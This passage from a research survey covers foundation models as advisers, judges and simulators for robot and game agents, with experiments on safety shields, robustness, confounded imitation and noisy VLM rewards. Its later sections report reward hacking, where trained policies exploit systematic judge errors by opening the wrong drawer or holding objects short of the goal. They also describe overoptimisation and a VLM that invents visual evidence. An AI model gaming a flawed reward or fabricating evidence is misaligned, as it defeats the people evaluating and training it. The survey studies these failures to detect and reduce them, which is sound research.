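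| Task | VLA alone | With RCD | With VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89%, 1.66 | 78%, 0.93 | 89%, 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 93%, 0.40 | 85%, 0.26 | 93%, 0.34 |
| Find an object | 78%, 7.97 | 68%, 0.93 | 76%, 3.39 |
| Find, safety-trained | 85%, 1.12 | 82%, 0.26 | 85%, 0.86 |
| Fetch an object | 49%, 15.05 | 31%, 2.97 | 51%, 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57%, 3.47 | 37%, 1.74 | 56%, 3.01 |

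RCD had the lowest safety cost everywhere, but its task completion rate was 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points lower than that of the VLA alone, and its episodes were shorter. VICS-G reduced the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% with little change in completion. Which is better depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished task. Nguyen and colleagues chose VICS-G's settings on about a tenth of the episodes and then included those episodes in the results, which may make VICS-G look slightly better than it is.

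VICS-G isn't a shield, because its score guarantees nothing, and if it accepts a dead end at the outset, it never considers the alternatives. In a further experiment on the fetching task, the system could simulate four possible futures for each of up to three actions, at no more than one point in an episode. The share of tasks completed with no safety cost rose from 28% to 30%, a difference of four episodes out of 172.

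### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), extended this approach from robots to AI in general. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. This requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. In the ice example, the world model is the rule about slipping, the specification is "never enter the hole", and the verifier is the program that computes the safe set.

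Bounding a foundation model's advice to an agent is appealing because a proof only has to cover the small component that controls which actions the agent takes, as in the robot policy that Corsi, Kim and Fox split in two.

Critics reply that real environments are hard to describe in this way, a difficulty that *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* raised in 2016. Hu and colleagues' tests support the critics, since most of the collisions came from errors in how the system had described the scene rather than in the mathematics.

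The objection is weaker for narrow rules. Speed limits, joint limits and forbidden zones are easy to specify, and enforcing them prevents some serious accidents even if other harms remain possible. For those rules, a designer can also allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst about the environment. But this caution also restricts the agent. On the row of icy cells, a shield that allows for slips of three cells blocks "right" from cell 2 as well as from cells 3 and 4. If it allows for slips of four cells, an agent that starts at cell 1 can never leave that cell.

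## What broad training data gives an agent, and what it leaves out

All four views assume that a pretrained model already has some of the knowledge a task requires, but they differ first on how much. Control requires several kinds of knowledge. In the key-and-door task, the agent has to connect the words "open the door" with a goal, know that keys are portable and fit locks, and fetch the key before trying the door. If it works from camera images, it also has to recognise a key from any angle. A real robot would have to predict how the key moves when touched, and turn it in the lock without dropping it.

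The web contains plenty of text and pictures about meanings, objects and the usual order of steps in a task. It contains much less about forces and joint angles, because people don't write down how hard they grip a key. Broad data should therefore help an agent most with deciding what to do and least with controlling its movements. The experiments mostly fit this, although a model can also fail to use knowledge it has.

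### Training a robot with and without web data

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained versions of a household robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) on different mixtures of data. The full mixture included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, much more data from other robots, and web data such as captioned images and questions about pictures. The team left out one type of data at a time and tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that weren't in the training data.

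Leaving out the web data did not significantly affect performance on four chores: putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. With ten trials per chore, the test could have missed a small effect. Leaving out the other robots' data made the results significantly worse. Web data did help when a person asked for a kind of object missing from the robot data, and the team suspects this is because the web covers a broad range of physical objects.

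Web data also helped the model choose the next sub-task, such as "pick up the pillow". But general knowledge of how chores go wasn't enough. When GPT-4 chose the sub-tasks from a description of the chore and a list of common options, the robot did worse than with any other version, including those with no planning step. The full model did better than the version in which a human expert chose the sub-tasks. A newer model than GPT-4 might do better, but GPT-4 also had no training on this robot, the same lack of grounding that SayCan's value functions were meant to fix.

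The comparison probably understates the value of broad data. Like other VLAs, π0.5 starts from a VLM already trained on web data, so even the version "without" web data had some exposure to it.

Other studies found a similar pattern. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) reports that adding image-and-text data improved a robot's performance on unseen objects and tasks but didn't affect performance under familiar conditions. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) also credits such data for a robot's ability to handle new objects and concepts. In *CoT-WAM* (2026), a VLM passes its plan to a robot controller partly as an image of the goal. Removing the goal images lowered the robot's score by 1.2 percentage points on a standard set of tasks and by about 5 points on altered versions of them.

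Even a model trained on web data won't recognize every object. *VLA²* (2025) describes a robot system that can search the web during a task. Without the search and its stored results, success on two tasks involving Moutai, a brand of Chinese liquor, fell from 72% to 24% and from 88% to 36%. Average success across all the tasks in that test fell by only 11 points. Searching the web can therefore fill some gaps in object knowledge, at least when the missing name or appearance is online.

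### Moving the camera, the arm and the objects

LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on versions of these tasks, each with one thing changed. The table gives the success rates of two well-known models and the average drop across all ten.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop, ten models |
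|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 94% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 60% | 16% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37% | 7% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 77% | 79% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 25 points |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 23 points |

The camera may move up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance, so it is debatable whether the changes are modest, as Fei and colleagues call them. Still, a person steering the arm would cope with most of the changes.

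The two largest drops involve geometry. Photographs on the web show bowls from every side, so the VLM inside a VLA can probably still recognise a bowl from a new angle, but it lacks the link between that image and the movement that brings the gripper to the bowl. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes a VLA that expresses movements relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed room coordinates. This VLA's largest gains came under new camera views and starting poses, where it succeeded 70% and 66% of the time.

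Newer models are less brittle, but how well they cope depends on what changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model with no large-scale pretraining on robot data had a success rate of 98% on the original tasks and 96% with new starting poses, but only 61% with new camera views and 58% with new layouts.

More varied robot data can also help. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera views, but only from 22% to 30% with new starting poses. The training scenes varied in the same ways as the tests, so the camera result shows the value of training on a kind of change in advance, but doesn't show that the model would cope with one nobody had anticipated.

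The smaller drops are harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues found that the models' resistance to changes in lighting depended largely on a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less, so it may not mean that pretraining gave the models robust visual features. When the researchers blacked out the other camera completely, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts.

Changes in wording had a fairly small effect for a worse reason, which is that the model could learn to ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, which is possible only if the scene alone reveals the task. The model therefore didn't need the instruction during training, even though the language model inside it could read it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*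 (2026) similarly attributes differences in robustness to how the VLM's output reaches the controller rather than to the VLM. In its own model, a planner removes differences in wording before they reach the controller, but this doesn't help with changes in geometry, and success fell to 10% when the camera moved.

### Movements that are nearly the same

Fine motor skill poses a further problem, because many VLAs learn movements the way language models learn words. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior*, point out that a movement rarely has to match the recorded one exactly. If a person moved the gripper 1.0 cm to the left to grasp an object, 0.9 cm or 1.1 cm would probably have worked too. They define the "feasible action neighborhood" as a connected region around the best action a*, in which every action a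 has nearly the same value:

Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) ≤ δ

The usual training loss, −log P(recorded action), ignores this region. Suppose the recorded action is moving 1.0 cm. One model gives 40% to that action and 30% each to moving 0.9 cm and 1.1 cm. Another gives 40% to the recorded action and 30% each to moving 5 cm left and 5 cm right. Both have a loss of 0.92, although the first would nearly always grasp the object and the second would miss it 60% of the time.

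A model can also push the loss towards zero by putting all its probability on exactly 1.0 cm. Niu and colleagues saw this after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, and the resulting model did poorly in new situations. Reinforcement learning then spread the probability over more of the nearby movements and raised the success rate, but it needed a lot of practice. They add a penalty that pulls the model's probabilities towards a bell curve around its preferred movement, and report that this reduces the practice needed and improves success. The recordings show only one acceptable movement at a time, so someone has to add the tolerance for nearby movements by hand or let the robot discover it through practice.

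### Good plans and poor play

The gap between deciding and doing also appears in games. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on exploration problems without training them on those problems. The simplest was the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between levers, or "arms", that give rewards with different unknown probabilities. Models told to pull the best arm often settled on a poor one early, while models told to find out which arm was best did much better. With two arms and the better wording, GPT-4 was competitive with standard algorithms when one arm gave a reward at least 40 percentage points more often than the other, but it struggled when the difference was 20 points.

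The hardest problems were seven Atari games in which rewards are rare. GPT-4o received four recent frames and had to choose an action from a list. The table compares its scores with those of Rainbow, a reinforcement learning agent, at two points in Rainbow's training.

| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
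| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o did best in games where a simple idea was enough. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, it worked out that it should keep moving up. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly named the key as its goal but couldn't time its movements well enough to reach it. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap", though knowing to get the key is a very small part of what a player has to know. The term also doesn't fit every failure, since in Venture the model couldn't tell which figure it controlled.

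The team then tried GPT-4o as a temporary guide. While an agent learned Freeway with PPO, the VLM took over for short stretches at random moments. Over 100,000 steps, this agent learned much faster than PPO alone or PPO with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Sasso and colleagues chose Freeway because they already knew the VLM's strategy was correct for that game, and they present the result as an upper limit on the benefit.

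They conclude that foundation models should guide exploration and leave precise control to reinforcement learning. The scores in the table are good evidence that GPT-4o couldn't control most of these games itself, though newer models may well do better. The evidence for using foundation models to guide exploration is weaker because it comes from one favourable game.

### The model as a simulator

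A foundation model can also predict what an action will do, so an agent can practise on those predictions. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compares this role with that of actor, using a 25-cell grid in which the agent moves up, down, left or right to reach a reward.

The LLMs acted as simulators, predicting the next cell for each of the 100 combinations of cell and action. When the prompt stated the rules, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got all 100 right, while the two small Gemma models got 13 and 40. This prompt mostly tests whether a model can follow rules. A second prompt gave only the coordinates of two corners, so the models had to supply the rules from their training. GPT-4 got 96 right and Gemini 1.5 got 97. Their mistakes were along the edges of the grid, where they sometimes treated a legal move as blocked.

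The detailed prompt, as printed, mistakenly limits coordinates to values below n − 1, which would put the last row and column out of bounds. GPT-4 still scored perfectly, so it must have used the ordinary rule, presumably because it had learned from its training data how such grids work.

Chance events were much harder for the models to simulate. When Sasso and colleagues asked for random cells, no model came close to an even spread. When they asked GPT-4 to output 1 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise, it output 1 in 75% of cases. When they asked for 90%, it did so in 97%. An agent practising on simulated ice might therefore slip 3% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and learn that ice is safer than it is.

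As actors, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 reached the reward in 99 to 100% of episodes when the prompt gave its location. When the location was random and hidden, their best results were 84% and 86%. The agent had 50 steps, and 24 are enough to visit every cell, so a simple sweep would always have found the reward. The models tended to revisit parts of the grid they had already searched.

A reinforcement learning agent that first practised in GPT-4's simulation learned to search the whole grid, and it needed much less practice in the real grid than an agent trained from scratch. GPT-4 was therefore more useful as a simulator than as an actor once the task required a search, probably because a simulator only has to get one step right at a time, while an actor also has to remember where it has been and plan ahead.

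The result is promising, but the test case is very easy. The team stored GPT-4's answers so it rarely had to repeat a question, and a programmer could have written the same simulator in a few lines. The approach would be more useful in an environment that is hard to program, but the simulator's answers would also be hard to check there. The paper describes how to add a key to the grid, which requires the simulator to keep track of the past, but gives no results for it.

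### Recordings of people who knew more

Better coverage wouldn't fix every problem with recorded data. A person steering a robot to fetch a cup may know which cupboard the cup is in. The recording shows the robot going straight to the right cupboard, but not what the person knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model trained on such recordings can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

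Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict recordings of the expert. In these recordings, the expert opens box 1 half the time, and whenever the expert opens box 1 the prize is in it:

P(opens box 1) = 1/2

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = 1

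Both predictions are correct for the expert. Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and adds that choice to the history from which it predicts what comes next. In its training data, opening box 1 always meant that the prize was there, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

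The error comes from a confounder, a hidden fact that influences both the action and the result. The location of the prize determined the expert's choice, but it had no influence on the model's. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which Ortega and colleagues write with the "do" operator from the theory of causation:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 1/2

The model may still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it opened it.

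With repeated choices, the delusion can survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also consider a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After each pull, a model that treats its own choices as evidence updates its belief about which arm is best like this:

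new belief ∝ old belief × P(this choice | arm is best) × P(this result | this choice, arm is best)

The remedy is to drop the middle factor. If the model happens to pull arm 3 several times and gets no reward, its belief that arm 3 is the best changes as follows.

| Pulls of arm 3, all without a payout | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
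| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In the middle column, every failure makes the model more confident in arm 3, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm, and this outweighs the missing payout. In one of the paper's simulated runs, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and got five payouts, although arm 1 was the best. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, while the corrected version was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three of its runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect, and the calculation doesn't depend on them.

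Training a model to apply the remedy is harder than identifying it. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent choose its own actions during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what the right action would have been at each step. The agent then learns to predict the expert's choice from a history that includes its own choices. The expert must be present during training. With recordings alone, the method fails once the agent departs from the recorded action, because the rest of the recording shows what followed a different choice. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

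The problem also affects models that learn to imitate the recordings with the highest returns, the variant that Liu and colleagues include in their recipe for a foundation agent. In the example, asking the model for a prize doesn't tell it which box holds the prize.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent can see the key, the expert had no hidden knowledge, and copying the expert causes no delusion. Ortega and colleagues expect the worst errors where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more data. Reinforcement learning avoids this mistake because it treats the agent's actions as choices and learns only from their effects. Supporters of learning from experience can therefore argue that an agent may need practice even to match the people in the recordings, let alone surpass them.

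### Skill or memory

Success in a well-known game may also come from memory. All seven of Sasso and colleagues' Atari games date from the 1980s, and people have been posting guides to them online for decades. GPT-4o may have worked out from the screen that it should move up in Freeway, or it may have learned this from a description of the game. We can't tell which from its score in the original game.

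An adviser that has read a game's walkthrough is still useful in that game, but its score there is not a reliable sign of how it will do in an undocumented one. A walkthrough may also give little help to a model that has to play the game itself. GPT-4o scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the most discussed games in reinforcement learning, because written instructions don't contain the timing of a jump. Memorised text is therefore more likely to inflate estimates of a model's planning than of its control.

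A better test changes the task so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues did this by giving Wordle's colours new meanings. Sasso and colleagues hid the reward in a random cell, which has a similar effect because a memorised direct route to one particular cell would usually miss it.

If a model repeats its old answer after a task is altered, that is stronger evidence of memorisation than a lower score, which may only mean that the new task is harder. Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects already on the table. The models' success on tasks altered like this fell almost to zero, and they tended to keep picking up the original object. Adding distracting objects to a scene made little difference to half of the models, but moving the target caused a large drop in success, as one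 would expect if they had learned a position to reach for rather than which object to pick up. These models had memorised their robot demonstrations, not the web, so a VLA can lose the benefit of its broad training during the narrower training that follows.

Testing one change at a time also overstates a model's robustness. If a new camera view cut success to 60% of its original level and a new starting pose cut it to 40%, the two together would leave 24% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each combination of changes and found that success was consistently lower than independence would predict.

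## Whether training corrects the model's mistakes or exploits them

A model with gaps like these will sometimes give wrong advice, and the effect of further training depends mainly on whether that advice was an action or a reward. An agent can unlearn a wrong action if it also receives a true reward, because the action will bring little of that reward. A wrong reward is much harder to unlearn, because the agent uses it to judge everything it tries.

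In the key-and-door task, suppose the agent follows advice to toggle the locked door without the key, and starts with an estimate of 0.9 for that action. If each failure earns nothing and lowers the estimate by a tenth of its value, the estimate drops below 0.5 after six tries, and the agent switches to any other action it rates at 0.5. But if a judge mistakes the locked door for an open one and gives a reward of 1 each time, the same updates raise the estimate towards 1, so training strengthens the mistake.

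### Recovering from bad advice

Kadkol and Wong tested how well an agent recovers from bad advice when its reward is always true. The LLM Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the advice as if-then programs, using a description of the task and the documentation for a small programming language. When a program failed, they described the failure to the LLM and asked it for a correction, which they did about six times for the longest task. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. It took a random action with probability ε/2, followed the program with probability ε/2, and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated Q-value. As ε fell from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, the program's share of the actions fell from 25% to 2.5%.

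Their first method also trained the network on the program's successful episodes before practice began. The network then tended to prefer the actions in those episodes, including the wrong ones. Their second method, value warm-starting, keeps the information about which situations are promising but drops the program's choice of actions. One network learns to imitate the program and then plays 200 episodes by itself. Another learns from those episodes, failures included, to predict the return that follows each observation o, written V(o). The agent's Q-values start as

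Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

At first, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. But each update moves Q(o, a) towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next observation, which V already supplies. Suppose V is 0.8 when the agent holds the key and 0.5 when it doesn't. With γ at 0.99, the estimate for "pick up" moves towards 0.79 and the estimate for "turn left" stays near 0.50. The agent learns to pick up the key because doing so leads to an observation with a higher value, even if the program would have chosen a different action.

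The main test used UnlockPickup, the longer MiniGrid task with a box behind the locked door. Kadkol and Wong started with a program that had access to the full state of the grid and solved the task perfectly. They divided it into eight sub-skills and replaced five of these with random actions, one or two at a time, which gave 15 damaged versions. The table shows average returns, out of a maximum of 1, for four of the versions with one damaged sub-skill.

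| Sub-skill made random | Advice alone | Agent with value warm-starting |
|---|---|---|
| Toggling the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

A DQN without advice stayed near zero return. With two damaged sub-skills, most agents reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest agent, whose advice was random on the way to both the door and the box, levelled off at about 0.6. So the agents could do much better than their advice, and how fast they improved on it depended on which part was bad.

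Agents that used the first method with the same damaged advice started well but collapsed to almost zero between 500,000 and one million steps. When one sub-skill was damaged, they had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps. Kadkol and Wong explain that practice overwrote the imitated behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the missing sub-skill. But the collapse also happened when the damage barely affected the advice, so unlearning mistakes can't be the whole cause.

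The experiment may be easier for the agent than real advice, because a random action is sometimes right, while an LLM's program may make the same wrong move every time. Kadkol and Wong also wrote some flawed programs by hand, the worst of which could toggle the door before fetching the key. On UnlockPickup, agents that learned from that program levelled off at a return of about 0.1, while agents with better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. This test used only the first method, so it doesn't show whether value warm-starting can handle consistent mistakes.

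### A judge that is 95% accurate

Now suppose the agent has no true reward and learns only from a judge. Before training, 1% of the states the agent reaches are successes. The judge rewards 95% of successes (its true positive rate) and 5% of failures (its false positive rate). Out of 10,000 states, it rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so only 16% of its rewards go to successes.

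These errors don't necessarily prevent the agent from learning. If they are random, a success still earns 0.95 on average and a failure only 0.05, so the agent earns the most by succeeding. The share of rewards that go to actual successes also rises as the agent improves, from 68% when it succeeds 10% of the time to 95% when it succeeds half the time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors change the outcome of training. They studied language models that learn by comparing each attempt with the average of its group. If p is the share of attempts that fail, their simplest model gives

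rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If J is positive, failures die out and noise only slows this down, but if J is negative, failures take over. In the example, J is 0.90, and by this formula learning starts about 2.6 times more slowly than with a perfect judge. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python while adding artificial errors to its rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

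However, a foundation model's errors are often systematic. Suppose the judge always mistakes one kind of failure for success, such as a gripper holding a can just above its container, and these cases account for its 5% false positive rate. Each such failure earns 1, while a real success earns 0.95 on average. An untrained agent also reaches these failures about five times as often as real successes, so it will probably learn to hold the can above the container. As it learns this, the false positive rate on its own behaviour approaches 100% and J falls from 0.90 to −0.05, although the judge hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that vary during training, and say that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

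This weakens the argument that judging is a safer role for a model than acting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) adds that LLM judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. If so, a model's mistakes are more often the kind an agent can exploit.

### False positives and missed successes

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, compared agents trained with and without rewards from a VLM. Each task came with written instructions, and the VLM, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on expert play, rewarded the agent when its behaviour resembled the current instruction. All the agents learned with PPO and received the task's own rare reward. The scores below reflect how reliably the agents completed each part of the task, and aren't comparable across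 games.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM judging single images | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM judging several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with the VLM's rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward in all three games, though only slightly worse in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Similarity is a poor test of success because instructions such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words. The VLM also gave high scores to behaviour that completed only half of an instruction or did the steps in the wrong order.

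In Crafter, a survival game, about 98% of the rewards the judges gave on recorded test data were correct, yet the agents still did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar situations agents get into during training. They also found that the fixed instructions held agents back, for example by not covering what to do in a zombie attack, so false rewards probably explain only part of the poor performance.

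They tested each kind of error separately, using simulated judges that read the game's internal state. One judge missed some successes, and another rewarded every success but also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong places. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missed successes did.

In a separate test on three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a novelty bonus and no judge always learned to reach the exit. Having no judge is equivalent to having one that misses every success. Adding a perfect judge made learning somewhat faster. When the judge also gave small rewards near each target, only 73% of runs reached the exit. When it rewarded instructions in any order, 17% did. Those agents kept going to the door for the final instruction's reward without having fetched the key.

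The accompanying theory is weaker. It shows only that a known upper limit on the agent's loss stops applying once a judge overrates a state, not that the loss grows. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards in their tasks were extremely rare and that the tasks may exaggerate the harm of false positives. In an easier task, credit for partial progress may help the agent explore.

Their remedy, BiMI, gives one reward per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold that about 90% of genuine successes pass. It also subtracts the frequency with which the judge has been rewarding that instruction:

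reward = max(1 − frequency, 0) if the similarity passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise

If the judge credited the agent with "climb the ladder" at 30% of steps in the last round, the reward for it drops to 0.7. In MiniGrid, BiMI raised the two VLM agents' scores from 12.4 to 37.5 and from 19.4 to 33.6. Adding the novelty bonus raised them to 57.7 and 56.2, barely above the 55.5 that the bonus achieved alone. The combination helped much more in Montezuma's Revenge, where scores rose to 0.267 and 0.279. In Crafter, the combination still did far worse than the novelty bonus alone, partly because BiMI penalises actions that the agent must repeat to survive, such as drinking water.

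### Tuning the judge before training

A newer VLM can fail in the same way. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg, with a VLM's verdict at each step as the only reward. Over five runs, the measured reward rose steadily while true success stayed at zero.

The likely reason is that, in their tests on clips from expert demonstrations of this task, the VLM rewarded 5.3% of the unfinished states and only 0.6% of the finished ones. J was therefore negative, and an unfinished state was about nine times as likely to be rewarded as a finished one. Querying the VLM at every step made the problem worse. A judge with a 5% false positive rate gives about five unearned rewards during a failed attempt of 100 steps, compared with 0.05 on average if it judges only once, at the end.

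Their method of having a second VLM rewrite the judge's instruction, called Demo2Reward, scores each version on the demonstrations as

score = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that earn no reward. The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding a false reward count a hundred times as much as recognising a success. For the task of placing a can, the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007, out of a maximum of 1.01. But a judge that never gives a reward would score 1.00, and a search that finds an instruction producing such a judge rarely goes on to find a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times, with up to 100 rewrites each, and kept the best result.

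The tuned judges were strict. For the nut, the tuned VLM recognised 15% of the finished states and rewarded none of the unfinished ones. In the can task, J fell from 0.74 to 0.69 because the tuned judge missed more successes, yet the agent learned much better. When successes are rare, removing false rewards can matter more than the change in J indicates. If only 1% of cases were successes, about 4% of the original judge's rewards would have gone to real successes.

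In the main experiments, where the VLM gave one verdict per attempt, Demo2Reward raised success on the MetaWorld tasks by up to 40%. When a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with a true reward. These large gains required 3 to 10 demonstrations and no extra computation during training.

Some of the tuned instructions are odd, though. One describes a blue stick as red, which matches how the VLM perceives the scene. Another accepts a mug under a coffee machine only if a green dot is visible near the spout. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such instructions may fail if the scene looks different during training. The demonstrations come from experts, so they show unfinished tasks but few of the mistakes a learning robot makes.

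*VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler way to make a judge stricter, counting an attempt as a success only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. Even models built for robotics can be too lenient. Lee and colleagues report that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot still holding the toy monkey above the towel. Such errors may be why practice with this judge helped so little on that task.

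### Success and exploitation together

Training can also correct some mistakes while it exploits others. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened only the upper drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes in these rates in percentage points.

| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
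|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Somebody who tracked only the success rate would conclude that both judges worked. Checking Robometer's overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, hardly better than chance. This weakness barely affected the average because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

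Training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Robometer gives successes 0.80, wrong-drawer failures 0.75, and other failures, which achieve nothing, 0.10. The average score at the starting frequencies is about 0.31, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common. Successes score only 0.05 higher than wrong-drawer failures, so most of the gain in reward comes from avoiding the other failures.

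Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict results on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube that sat next to a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the robot to stack the decoy in one of three layouts. The share of decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and didn't rise in the other two. Because the prediction came before the results, it supports the rule more strongly than an explanation made up afterwards would.

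The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

The fix is to score each attempt again on images in which every object the instruction doesn't name is back in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer looks like doing nothing. With this reward, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene, which is easy in a simulator and may be difficult elsewhere. It also wouldn't help with a mistake that involves the right object, such as gripping a patient's arm too hard.

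### Why some studies see no exploitation

Baumli and colleagues found no reward hacking within their training budget, perhaps partly because training ended too early for it to appear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the measured reward lowers the true reward, and a study can end before reaching that stage.

Gao and colleagues showed this pattern for language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could compare the reward used in training with the one they treated as true. They measured how far the trained model's outputs had moved from the starting model's, using KL divergence. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of this divergence, so quadrupling the divergence only about doubled the gain. The gold reward then declined, and an experiment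 that ended before that point would have shown only improvement.

More capable judges should delay the decline, but they need to be accurate on the behaviour that training produces. Huang and colleagues' judges did well on recorded play and badly on that behaviour. A judge can also be safe with one agent but not with another, if only the second reaches states that the judge misjudges. An agent that starts from good demonstrations and practises briefly may never reach those states, while one that explores widely for millions of steps has many more chances to do so.

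Studies also differ in what they count as exploitation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a VLM that answers a question about a chart correctly but invents the visual evidence, which a test of answers alone would miss. The paper also separates rewarded failures that appear only after training from those the original model already had, so that training isn't blamed for the earlier ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that VLMs in training often learn to guess from the text instead of using the image.

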